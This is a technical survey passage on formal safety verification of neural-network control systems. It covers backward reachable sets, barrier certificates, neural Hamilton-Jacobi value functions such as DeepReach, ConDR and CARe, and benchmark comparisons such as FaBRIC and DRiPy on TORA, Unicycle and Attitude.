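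Mitchell's example is a toggle circuit, a small transistor circuit whose output has twice the period of its input. Forward analysis had already shown that the circuit works correctly and that a chain of such circuits can count. Mitchell used a first-order calculation of how quickly nearby runs converge to estimate that backward errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more within a short simulation. He did not run the backward analysis, so this is a prediction.

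A large error can be harmless, though. If the unsafe set of the loop x(t+1) = (2/3)x(t) is [4, 8], the true set twenty steps back runs from about 13,300 to 26,600, so an error of 66 is only half a percent of its distance from the origin. A start near the origin is still easily certified as safe, and the set moves outside any realistic region in far fewer than twenty backward steps.

Wrapping adds more error when a system contracts strongly along a diagonal and hardly at all across it. Its backward sets become long diagonal strips, and a box around each strip contains mostly safe states. Contraction can therefore make wrapping worse even when the expansion alone would be harmless.

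In the doubling example, by contrast, negative states move apart going forward and together going backward, so the excess from the first step was halved at the second.

### One step at a time or all at once

A *concrete* method computes one backward set, encloses it in a simple shape and uses that shape as the next target. A *symbolic* method keeps the equations of all the steps and solves them together. To find the set five steps back, it solves for states x(0) that have a sequence x(1), …, x(5) consistent with the model and ending in the unsafe set. It draws a box only around the possible values of x(0). For the turning plant, eight symbolic steps give the original square.

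Joint computation removes the error from intermediate boxes but not the error from relaxation. In the doubling example, it does not help by itself because there is no boxing error to remove. It helps once the analysis recomputes the network's bounds over the smaller sets it has already found.

| Calculation of the two-step set | Result | Start [0.5, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds over [−8, 8], one step at a time | [−2, 2.67] | false alarm |
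| The same bounds, both steps jointly | [−2, 2.67] | false alarm |
| Jointly, with new bounds over the one-step set | [−2, 1.33] | false alarm |
| Jointly, with new bounds over both sets | [−2, −0.75] | certified |

One more round over [−2, −0.75] gives the exact set, because the neuron is inactive throughout it.

Rober and colleagues compared three of their algorithms on the double integrator. They measured the error of the final set as its excess area divided by the area of the tightest box around the true set, which they estimated by simulation. An error of 24.5 therefore means the computed box has 25.5 times the area of the tightest box.

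| Algorithm | Treatment of the steps | Final error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | one at a time | 24.5 | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | jointly, in a single pass | 4.68 | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | one at a time, then jointly in a second pass | 2.97 | 1.43 s |

HyBReach-LP removes four-fifths of the error at no extra cost in time, and Rober and colleagues recommend it over the other two.

Some error remains even when HyBReach-LP divides the current set into a 100-by-100 grid of cells. Rober and colleagues plotted two states from which the constraints allow a path to the target that passes through the computed boxes but misses the true sets. Such paths are possible because the algorithm divides only the current step's set into cells. For every later step, it relaxes the network once over a whole box, and these looser bounds permit inputs that the policy would never produce. Boxing the final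 set can't be the cause of the remaining error, since the reference is itself a box.

Linear programs remain quick to solve as the number of steps grows, so a fully symbolic method is practical for linear plants. Mixed-integer programs become slower to solve because each step adds another copy of the network's integer variables. For their nonlinear robot, Rober and colleagues therefore took a symbolic step after every third concrete one. The symbolic sets were visibly tighter than the concrete ones, but the bounds still loosened over time, partly because the true sets became less rectangular.

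Akinwande and colleagues combine the concrete and symbolic calculations differently. They first find a concrete box for each step by repeatedly relaxing the plant and the network over the latest box, until its volume stops shrinking appreciably. They then run the symbolic calculation only inside these boxes. Their algorithm needs no limits on the control input and extends the refinement loop of DRIP, which handles only linear plants. They also use forward analysis for most of the horizon, which leaves fewer steps for the backward analysis.

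### Ending the recursion

The analysis can avoid accumulating further error by stopping early if the over-approximation P̄ⱼ lies inside an earlier exact set Pᵢ. The true set Pⱼ then lies inside Pᵢ too, so any state that can reach Pⱼ in one step can also reach Pᵢ in one step. Pⱼ₊₁ therefore lies inside Pᵢ₊₁, Pⱼ₊₂ inside Pᵢ₊₂ and so on, and every later set falls within those the analysis has already found. If none of the sets up to step j contains a starting state, the system is safe at every horizon. Rober and colleagues prove this by induction, and the result allowed them to stop after one step with the quadrotor.

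Their lemma requires the containing set to be exact, as the unsafe set always is. With a symbolic method, P̄ⱼ might lie inside P̄ᵢ only because P̄ᵢ includes spurious states, whose predecessors the method never computes. A concrete method computes those predecessors too, because it uses all of P̄ᵢ as a target, so the containing set can be an over-approximation.

In both cases the analysis has found a region S that contains the unsafe set and all predecessors of the states in S. The set of states outside S is therefore *positively invariant*, which means that every run that starts outside S stays outside S.

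### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate establishes such a region without any stepping. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also zero or negative at every possible successor of x.

A run begins with B ≤ 0 and the third condition keeps B ≤ 0, so by the second condition the run never enters the unsafe set. In the doubling example, B(x) = −x proves that [0.5, 1] is safe forever, because B is negative on [0.5, 1] and positive on [−8, −4], and states at or above zero never move.

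The third condition concerns a single step, so looseness in the bounds does not compound. The check succeeds if the successors clear the boundary by more than the error in their bounds. Stable loops make this easier. With x(t+1) = (2/3)x(t), the interval [−3, 3] maps into [−2, 2], which leaves a margin of 1 for relaxation error, model error or both. The contraction that inflates backward sets therefore makes a barrier easier to verify. The barrier −x has no such margin at zero, and it correctly fails under the drift of −0.1.

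*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states that a discrete-time system is safe for all time if and only if it has a barrier certificate. The argument above shows that a system with a barrier certificate is safe. For the converse, let B be 0 on every state that the system can reach and 1 elsewhere. This B is a valid barrier for any safe system, but writing it down requires already knowing the reachable states, so the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find a barrier.

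They also use a *K-inductive* version, in which B may rise temporarily as long as K low values in a row guarantee that the next is low. The analyst must then also check the first K values from every starting state.

In continuous time, the third condition applies only where B = 0, because a run cannot get from negative to positive values without crossing zero. At those states, B must be falling along the motion:

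∇B(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0.

### Neural barriers and their proofs

Researchers now often use a neural network for B. Training on sampled states can make the conditions hold at those samples, but the proof must also cover the states between them. The usual approach alternates between training the network and running a verifier that looks for counterexamples.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Each training step passes whole sets of states through the network, as zonotopes, and penalises the worst value that any state in a set could produce. For the third condition, the method splits the state space, discards the pieces where B cannot be zero, and bounds the product ∇B·f on the rest. If the loss reaches zero, the certificate is proven valid.

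Set-based training succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables. FOSSIL, which alternates training and verification, succeeded in 70% of runs on a six-dimensional benchmark and 80% on an eight-dimensional one. On the eight-dimensional benchmark, FOSSIL took 48 seconds on average and set-based training took one. FOSSIL was faster on four benchmarks, in one case taking 0.1 seconds when set-based training took 19. Set-based training's success in every run also depends on choosing a suitable network for each problem, since some other architectures and settings never succeeded. The benchmarks are ordinary differential equations that don't include a learned policy.

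The size of the barrier network is another limit. Verifiers that use mixed-integer programs or general logic solvers slow down sharply as the network grows. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace them with CROWN-style linear bounds, which they extend from the network's output to its gradient. The gradient involves products of uncertain quantities, and these need a relaxation of their own. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

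pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. Where the bounds are too loose, the method splits the region and repeats the analysis. It verified larger networks than the logic solvers could handle. A control barrier function requires only that *some* permitted input keeps the system safe, so by itself it does not certify a particular policy.

When a check with loose bounds fails, either the barrier is wrong or the bounds may be too weak to verify it. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, resolve this ambiguity for ReLU barriers, which are piecewise linear and have no defined gradient at the kinks between linear regions. They prove that the set bounded by B = 0 is positively invariant if and only if the motion never points outward in any linear region that the boundary passes through or runs along.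 Their algorithm finds one such region and follows the boundary from neighbour to neighbour. If a region fails the test, the candidate is not a barrier, although the system may still be safe and have a different one.

Alavi and colleagues certified by far the largest systems, a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in 13 minutes and a traffic model with 1,000 state variables in nine minutes. Both systems are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. Raising a variable also never makes an unsafe state safe, as when the unsafe set is traffic density above a threshold.

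Under these conditions, B can be monotone too. Checking a whole box of states then requires only its lowest and highest corners, because every other state in the box lies between them. The condition to check is that if B is low at the lowest corner, it is also low at the successor of the highest corner. The number of simulator queries then grows only in proportion to the dimension, provided the number of boxes does not grow with the dimension.

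A robot that must steer around an obstacle does not fit this description, because moving far enough in any direction makes it safe again. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the standard embedding tracks the lowest and highest corners of a box around the state, so it can bring back the wrapping effect.

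## Proofs about neural value functions

A neural value function gives more information than a barrier because it provides a backward reachable tube for every horizon up to T. It is also harder to get right because it must solve the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality, whereas a barrier only has to meet three conditions with some margin.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the grid with such a network, which takes the state and the time as inputs and outputs V. Each training step draws about 65,000 random points, computes the residual (the left-hand side of the variational inequality) at each one, and adjusts the network to bring the residual closer to zero. A second term in the loss pulls V towards g when no time remains, since otherwise a constant function could also satisfy the equation. Training starts with no time remaining and gradually lengthens the horizon.

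The residual depends on the slopes of V, and the slopes of a ReLU network are constant within each linear region. Bansal and Tomlin therefore used sine activations. Their main test was Air3D, a pursuit between two vehicles whose state is their relative position and heading. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations had errors about ten times as large as those of the sine network.

Training on Air3D took 16 hours on one GPU, and the volume of the tube was off by 0.43%. Describing the same game with three coordinates per vehicle doubled the dimension, but training took only an hour longer and the result was about as accurate. A nine-dimensional game with two evaders and one pursuer took 20 hours. Its tube included positions from which the pursuer can force the evaders to hit each other. Analyzing each pair separately misses these positions.

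This procedure does not bound the error between the sampled points, and Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make theoretical guarantees difficult. DeepReach also assumes a known plant and the best possible control, so it approximates the unavoidable tube, not the tube of a given policy.

### Which way the error points

For a candidate value function W, let

r = ∂W/∂τ − H(x, ∇W).

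W is a subsolution if W ≤ g and r ≤ 0 everywhere. A smooth subsolution never lies above the true value V. Suppose the controller always chooses the best input according to the slopes of W. As the remaining time shrinks, W changes at a rate of at least −r whatever the disturbance does, so it never falls. Since g ≥ W, the controller can guarantee that g stays at or above W's starting value, so V is at least that value.

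If r is at most δ instead of zero, W can fall at a rate of at most δ, and the same argument gives

W(τ, x) ≤ V(τ, x) + δτ.

Every state in the true tube therefore has W ≤ δT, so the set of all states satisfying this bound is a sound over-approximation of the tube. Givens and colleagues prove this as a corollary in their work on ConDR, but establishing δ is the hard part.

The argument also works for a fixed policy, with H_π in place of H. In the doubling example, the policy's true value just below zero is 2^τ x + 4. Suppose a network learns a slightly wrong growth rate.

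| Learned value for x < 0 | Residual | Edge of the tube at τ = 4 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(0.9τ) x + 4 | positive | −0.33 | calls −0.3 safe, but its run reaches −4.8 |
| 2^τ x + 4 | zero | −0.25 | none |
| 2^(1.1τ) x + 4 | negative | −0.19 | calls −0.2 unsafe, but its run stops at −3.2 |

The shift corrects the first row. If the learned value is kept from falling below −2, the lowest value of g, its residual never exceeds 0.42. Over four units of time the shift is 1.66, and the states with a learned value of at most 1.66 extend to −0.19, past the true edge at −0.25.

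DeepReach's loss uses the absolute value of the residual, so it penalises positive and negative residuals equally. When Givens and colleagues compared DeepReach with known solutions, the learned value function was too high at about a third of states on Air3D and about half on the six-dimensional version.

### Small residuals, wrong values

A residual close to zero at every sampled point does not guarantee that the value is nearly correct. An example is the equation |dV/dx| = 1 between 0 and 4, with V = 0 at both ends. The viscosity solution, which gives the distance to the nearer end, is a tent of height 2. A zigzag with two peaks of height 1 also has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its corners, and random samples almost never land on a corner. Yet the zigzag is 0 at x = 2, where the viscosity solution peaks. A smooth network must round the corners, which creates a large residual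 in a narrow band. Training can reduce the loss by narrowing the band without correcting the values on either side.

In *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026) tested whether training finds such folded solutions. They used a pursuit game with a known answer on a circle and on its two- and four-dimensional equivalents. They trained four kinds of network ten times on each. A standard network with periodic inputs converged to a folded solution in all 30 runs. In four dimensions, its median run was within 5% of the true value at only 16% of states, despite a small loss. A network that also received the distance between the players succeeded in all 30 runs.

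Folded solutions can err in either direction. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that with a controller but no disturbance, a function that satisfies the inequality almost everywhere lies on or above the true value, so any error is in the dangerous direction. In the game that Jimenez and colleagues studied, the pursuer is faster and acts as the disturbance, and folded solutions lie on or below the true value. When both players affect the Hamiltonian, it may be neither convex nor concave, and neither argument applies.

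For a fixed policy, only the disturbance remains to be optimised, so folded solutions are conservative by the argument of Jimenez and colleagues. If there is also no disturbance, both arguments apply, and a function that fits almost everywhere must be exact. Verifying a given policy is therefore easier in this respect than finding the best control, although no trained network fits perfectly.

Extra training data can also help a network avoid wrong solutions. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) generate approximate values by simulation. From a random state, they try 100 control sequences, keep the best, and repeat the search around it, for ten rounds. They use the smallest g along the best run as a label and train the network on both the labels and the residual. Apart from time-step error, a label cannot exceed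 the true value, because no sampled sequence beats the best control.

Plain DeepReach failed even on a simple drone that moves only up and down, with a mean squared error of 7.81, compared with 0.009 with the labels. The labels also raised the share of the state space recovered as safe from 71% to 94% on a 13-dimensional quadrotor, and from 38% to 97% on a 40-dimensional system. These shares come from a statistical test, not a proof. MADR, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) places in the same family, extends the approach to adversarial disturbances.

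### Checking the residual everywhere

In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on the residual instead of sampling it. They write the network, its slopes and the plant's equations as a single formula for dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. dReal either finds a state and time at which the residual exceeds a chosen limit or proves that there are none. It handles sines and exponentials by allowing a small numerical tolerance, which can produce a false counterexample but not a false proof.

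One limit, ε₁, applies to the difference between the learned value and g at the final time T. The other, ε₂, applies to the size of the residual at every time. If dReal proves both, the learned value at time t differs from the true one by at most

ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

Applying the earlier argument in both directions gives an under-approximation as well as an over-approximation. The dReal check also rules out badly folded solutions, because it covers the narrow bands that random samples miss. However, the argument holds only for runs that remain, until time T, within the region that dReal checked.

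When dReal finds a counterexample, training resumes with a tenth of the samples drawn near it. Solanki and colleagues demonstrate this loop on a double integrator with no disturbance over a horizon of one time unit, using a network with a single hidden layer of 16 sine neurons. They compute a forward set that grows from a disc, although the method and its code also handle backward sets.

| Limit on the value error | Time for the check | Result |
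|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27, after retraining | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 s | counterexample |

The checks took about two and three-quarter hours in total. Further training could not reach the last limit. An error of 0.243 is large here. The initial disc is x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.5, and adding 0.243 to the right-hand side would increase its radius from 0.71 to 0.86.

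The theory covers the best control against the worst disturbance for a known nonlinear plant of any dimension. In practice, dReal limits the size of the network that can be verified. DeepReach's networks have three layers of 512 neurons.

### Learning from below

ConDR, short for Conservative DeepReach, keeps the large networks and tries to make their remaining errors safe. Givens and colleagues define the value as

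V(τ, x) = g(x) − τ · softplus(N(τ, x)),

where N is the network's output and softplus(y) = ln(1 + e^y), which is always positive. V therefore equals g when no time remains and lies below g at every other time, whatever the network's weights. This guarantees one of the two conditions for a subsolution. The other, r ≤ 0, depends on training.

The main loss term is max(0, r + ε), where ε is a small safety margin. It is zero when r is at most −ε and grows in proportion to any excess, so an error smaller than ε still leaves the residual r below zero. With this term alone, the network could classify every state as unsafe without penalty. A second term therefore requires r to be close to −ε or V to be close to g at each point, and a third mildly penalises residuals far below −ε.

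With only the main term, the network classified every state in Air3D as unsafe. A filter that used it always overrode the original controller and collided in 35% of runs, compared with 18% without a filter. The network's gradients gave no useful direction to steer.

Let V_ε be the exact solution of the inequality with the margin included. Givens and colleagues prove that

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V.

The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution. The lower bound holds because V − ετ satisfies the shifted conditions and V_ε is the largest function that does. With the usual margin of 0.02 and a horizon of 1, V_ε is at most 0.02 below V.

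This theorem applies to V_ε, which the network only approximates. To certify the network itself, the analyst needs a δ that bounds its residual everywhere, but Givens and colleagues only estimate δ from samples. They draw 200,000 random states and times and choose a δ just above the 99th percentile of the violations. This shows with 99.9% confidence that the residual stays within δ on 99% of the sampled region. The residual could be much larger in the other 1%, and a run could pass through that part of the region, so the shifted tube has not been proved to be an over-approximation.

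The tests covered two versions of the two-vehicle pursuit, three cooperating vehicles, and a quadrotor that must avoid a cylinder. The false-negative rate, which is the share of unsafe states that a network classifies as safe, is available only for the two smaller systems because there is no known solution to compare with in nine or 13 dimensions.

| Dimensions | False negatives, DeepReach | False negatives, ConDR | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, DeepReach | Collisions, ConDR |
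|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22% | 0.09% | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 1.23% | 0.06% | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| 9 | – | – | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 13 | – | – | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The collision rates come from starting states that nobody had verified as safe, so perhaps no controller could have prevented some of the collisions. But ConDR also collided from starting states known to be safe, in 7.8% of runs against a learned adversary in six dimensions, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach. The false-negative rate covers states across the whole region, while a filter has to act near the edge of the tube, where small errors matter most.

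Much of ConDR's lower false-negative rate comes from its larger tube. When Givens and colleagues shifted each method's tube until it missed at most 1% of unsafe states, ConDR's tube was 2% smaller than DeepReach's in three dimensions and slightly larger in six. ConDR had a clearer advantage as a filter. On Air3D, DeepReach could match ConDR's zero collisions only by intervening at least 60% more often.

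The margin can also compensate for errors in the plant model. If r ≤ −ε everywhere under the model and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε, the learned tube still contains the true tube. In tests that altered the vehicles' speeds, collision rates stayed steady until the mismatch reached about ε and then rose. Like DeepReach, ConDR assumes the best possible control and a plant model written in advance.

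### One network for many obstacle layouts

A value function normally applies to one unsafe set, so moving an obstacle requires retraining. Jang and Xiao train a single network that also takes the nearby obstacles as input. They cap g at a constant c, which leaves the safe set unchanged. A robot with top speed v then needs to consider only obstacles within a distance of vτ + c, because it cannot get close enough to any others to bring g below c.

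Their construction also subtracts a softplus term from a slightly smoothed obstacle distance. Unlike ConDR, they reward the network for a higher value to keep it from classifying everything as unsafe, and penalise violations of the residual condition only where they would affect the result. Training repeatedly searches for the obstacle layouts with the worst violations.

On a three-dimensional car model, their network had no collisions and classified no unsafe state as safe in nine kinds of layout, to within the accuracy of the grid used for comparison. It failed in some crowded layouts, where it had to merge obstacles because it accepts only six at a time. On a ten-dimensional quadrotor, between 0.004% and 0.16% of runs collided, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% for DeepReach, which was retrained for each layout. In dense layouts, the network recovered only 79% of the reference safe set.

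Jang and Xiao check the residual condition only by experiment, so they do not claim formal soundness. Their method assumes the best possible control, known dynamics and no disturbance.

### Certificates for a given policy

In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove properties of the final network for a fixed policy in discrete time. They reverse the sign, so V ≤ 0 marks the region they certify. As with a barrier certificate, the proof must show that every state in this region is safe and that its successor is also in the region. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation guides the training, but the proof does not use it, so V need not be close to the true value function.

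A mixed-integer program checks both conditions exactly, but each call finds only one counterexample, and verifying a small network for a four-dimensional system can take over two hours. Yang and colleagues therefore first remove most violations with a fast gradient-based search. They also train the network so that neighbouring states tend to share activation patterns, which leaves fewer linear pieces to verify. Their method produced verified networks for all nine of their benchmark tasks.

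In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for whole regions of violations instead of single points. They use random decision trees, as Marzari and colleagues did for preimages, to find boxes that probably contain violations, and then draw training samples from these boxes. The mixed-integer program still has to verify the finished network.

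The table compares the two searches on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified share is the proportion of states that lie in the certified region, out of all those from which the policy stays safe for 100 simulated steps.

| Task | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, enumeration | Time, gradient search | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
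| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Enumeration was faster on every task but barely changed the certified share on three of them. Clement and colleagues attribute the slightly smaller region for the cart and pole to its curved boundary, which boxes approximate poorly.

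The proof applies to a ReLU network trained to imitate the closed loop, not to the plant's own equations. Clement and colleagues' safety theorem assumes this network matches the real closed loop exactly throughout the certified region, which a network trained on samples will rarely do. They suggest adding a margin to the successor condition to cover any mismatch, but their experiments do not include one.

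They use the certificate in a filter that lets any controller act while the next state stays in the certified region and otherwise switches to the verified policy. In simulations of the racing car with steering delay and sensor errors, the original controller crashed in all five runs and the filtered one in none. The filter also braked when the predicted state left the certified region, which is not part of the proof. The verified policy crashed in four of the five runs when it drove alone, so those runs must have violated the proof's assumptions. One assumption is that the free space on either side of the car never changes, but it does change as the car passes obstacles.

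## Comparisons on shared benchmarks

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on their own systems, policies and computers, so the published run times and set volumes are hard to compare. Akinwande and colleagues ran several methods on the same nonlinear problems with the same solver and processor. Earlier backward methods scaled poorly on nonlinear systems.

### Three systems and nine policies

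Akinwande and colleagues adapted three problems from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify control systems. TORA is a cart on a spring, and the policy steadies it by rotating a weight inside the cart. Unicycle is a simplified car with a position, a heading and a speed. Attitude is a rotating rigid body that serves as a simple model of an aircraft. It has three variables for orientation and three for rates of rotation.

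Each system has three ReLU policies trained to imitate a model predictive controller. One has half as many neurons as the ARCH-COMP original, one has the same number, and one has twice as many.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 3 | 50, 100 or 200 | 20 steps of 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 | 250, 500 or 1,000 | 50 steps of 0.2 s |
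| Attitude | 6 | 3 | 32, 64 or 128 | 10 steps of 0.1 s |

Every method used the Gurobi solver on one desktop processor. Each solver call had a limit of 900 seconds for over-approximations and 600 seconds for the other tests. When a call ran out of time, Akinwande and colleagues used the bound the solver had proved so far, which keeps an over-approximation sound but makes it looser.

### Outer sets

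DRiPy, an algorithm for computing over-approximations, first encloses the plant's equations in polyhedra. For a term such as v cos θ, it divides the plane of speeds and headings into triangles and finds a lower and an upper value at each corner. Joining these values over each triangle gives a solid block, and together the blocks contain the graph of the function. As in BReach-MILP, a mixed-integer program then finds a box around the states that can lead to the target. DRiPy refines this box with DRIP's loop, building tighter blocks over it in each of up to ten rounds.

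Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, the multi-step mixed-integer method of Rober and colleagues. The table gives the volume of each method's box five steps back from the unsafe set, with ranges over the three policies.

| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.14 (1.1–1.4 s) | 0.16–0.17 (1.6–2.6 s) | 0.04 (5–7 s) |
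| Unicycle | 1,700–1,840 (4,740–5,501 s) | 151 (55–101 s) | 40–42 (125–1,898 s) |
| Attitude | 373,000 (1,872–2,257 s) | 25,700 (78–146 s) | 125 (627–1,166 s) |

With refinement, DRiPy's boxes are over 40 times smaller in volume than HyBReach-MILP's on the four-dimensional Unicycle benchmark and over 2,900 times smaller on the six-dimensional Attitude benchmark. Volume exaggerates the difference in high dimensions. Each side is on average about 2.5 times shorter on Unicycle and 3.8 times shorter on Attitude.

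The large ratios also reflect a weak baseline, because HyBReach-MILP often timed out on these two systems. On Attitude, its box fills 63% of the operating domain, even though Akinwande and colleagues gave it a coarser enclosure of the plant to reduce the timeouts. On Unicycle, its box is larger than one found by simple arithmetic. The domain limits the car's speed to 1, so the car can move at most one unit in five steps, and a box with a volume of about 72 must contain the backward set. Only the refined DRiPy boxes are smaller than that.

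TORA gives a fairer comparison of the two enclosures because every method finished within seconds. HyBReach-MILP was faster than DRiPy on this benchmark, and its boxes were slightly tighter than DRiPy's unrefined boxes, so DRiPy's advantage came entirely from refinement.

### Inner sets

Proving that a system reaches its goal requires under-approximations of the backward reachable set instead. To build one, *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) simulates sampled states until one reaches the goal in the required number of steps. A mixed-integer program then uses an over-approximation of the plant's dynamics to find the nearest state that might miss the goal. Every state closer than that must reach the goal, so a cube of that radius lies inside the true set. Repeating the search from other samples gives a union of cubes.

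Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a robot with two state variables over seven steps. With five cubes per step, the union covered an estimated 59% of the true sets and took 3.1 minutes to compute. With 25 cubes per step, it covered 94% and took 13.2 minutes. The seventh step took about half of the total time.

Akinwande and colleagues propose three alternative algorithms that each search for a single box inside DRiPy's outer box. Each algorithm accepts an inner box only after forward analysis confirms that every state in the box reaches the target.

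SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each state variable. It uses a line search to find the largest factors that pass the forward check. This takes many forward checks, and the result is poor if the true set lies off-centre.

CRISP reduces the number of forward checks by sampling. It spreads test states evenly through the outer box and keeps those that reach the target. It then takes the convex hull of these states, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and finds the largest box within it. If this box fails the forward check, CRISP repeats the search inside that box.

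CLEAN instead keeps the test states that miss the target and finds the largest box that contains none of them. It is meant for sets with holes or deep indentations, where the convex hull of the successful states would include failures. The search needs integer variables for every state it must exclude, so it can be slow.

| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.0005–0.0006 (33–66 s) | 0.00002–0.00008 (7–11 s) | 0.0004 (9–14 s) | 0.000002 (7–10 s) |
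| Unicycle | none | 0.006 (126–219 s) | 0.009–0.034 (117–191 s) | 0.015–0.017 (36–73 s) |
| Attitude | none | 0.0001 (5 hours) | 0.0007 (1.5 hours) | 0.0004 (4 hours) |

BURNS found the largest inner sets on TORA but none on Attitude or Unicycle. On Attitude it had trouble finding even one state that reaches the goal, because it samples the whole six-dimensional domain. Akinwande and colleagues tried up to 50 million samples before memory ran out. On Unicycle it found such states, but the cubes around them had zero volume. This can happen when the solver runs out of time before proving any positive radius, or when the enclosure is so loose that even the central state might miss the goal.

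The comparison may undervalue BURNS because Akinwande and colleagues wrote their own implementation and report the best result of ten attempts, whereas the original algorithm combines many cubes. Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) had already computed inner sets of nonlinear plants with constrained zonotopes in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, although Akinwande and colleagues call BURNS the only existing tool for such sets.

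All the inner sets are small. The goal sets have volumes of 0.16 for TORA and 1 for the other two systems, so CRISP's box on Attitude has less than a thousandth of the goal's volume. Losing states at one step also shrinks the later sets.

### Meeting in the middle

Akinwande and colleagues' main proposal, FaBRIC, splits a horizon of T steps into F steps of forward analysis from the starting states and B steps of backward analysis from the unsafe set A. Let U be the union of A and the backward sets for 1 to B steps. The system is safe if no forward set intersects A and the last forward set does not intersect U.

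If a run entered A within the first F steps, one of the forward sets would touch A. A run that entered A later would have to be in U at step F, which the last check rules out.

In the doubling example, two forward steps from [−0.3, 1] give [−1.2, 1]. One step back from the unsafe set [−8, −4] gives [−4, −2], so U is [−8, −2]. U does not overlap [−1.2, 1], which certifies three steps. A second backward step adds [−2, −1] to U, which then overlaps [−1.2, 1], so the analysis correctly fails to certify four steps.

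Proving arrival at a goal requires showing that the last forward set lies inside the inner set B steps before the goal. In the tests, Akinwande and colleagues used refined DRiPy for avoidance and CRISP for arrival. The baseline was an earlier forward method, also by Akinwande and others, that encloses the plant in the same kind of polyhedra.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, avoidance | FaBRIC, arrival |
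|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 10–17 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

Compared with forward analysis, FaBRIC was about three times slower on TORA's avoidance property, up to 7 times faster on Unicycle's and up to 1.7 times faster on Attitude's. These ratios overstate FaBRIC's speed for an engineer who wants to prove both avoidance and arrival, because one forward run covers both, while FaBRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each. With its two times added, FaBRIC is still 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on Unicycle but takes about twice as long on Attitude.

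FaBRIC runs only 3 of the 50 Unicycle steps and 2 of the 10 Attitude steps backward. Akinwande and colleagues considered only splits with at least three-quarters of the steps forward, because a backward step usually takes more computation. On the smallest Unicycle policy, five refined backward steps took 1,898 seconds in the earlier test, while FaBRIC's whole 50-step avoidance proof took 292 seconds. The results support finishing a forward proof with a few backward steps, but not long backward analysis of systems like these. Splitting the steps also means that a new starting set requires a new forward analysis.

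Some of the saving may come from solving shorter programs rather than from switching to backward analysis. On Unicycle, FaBRIC's forward part has four runs of ten steps and a final run of seven, and the programs get harder to solve with each step in a run. A forward-only analysis that ended with separate runs of seven and three steps would distinguish the two effects, but the comparison does not include one.

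Another weakness of the Unicycle proof is that the published domain limits the speed to between −1 and 1, but the car starts at 1.5. The backward sets leave out states outside this range, so the avoidance proof is complete only if the car stays within the limit from step 47 onwards. The limit may be a misprint.

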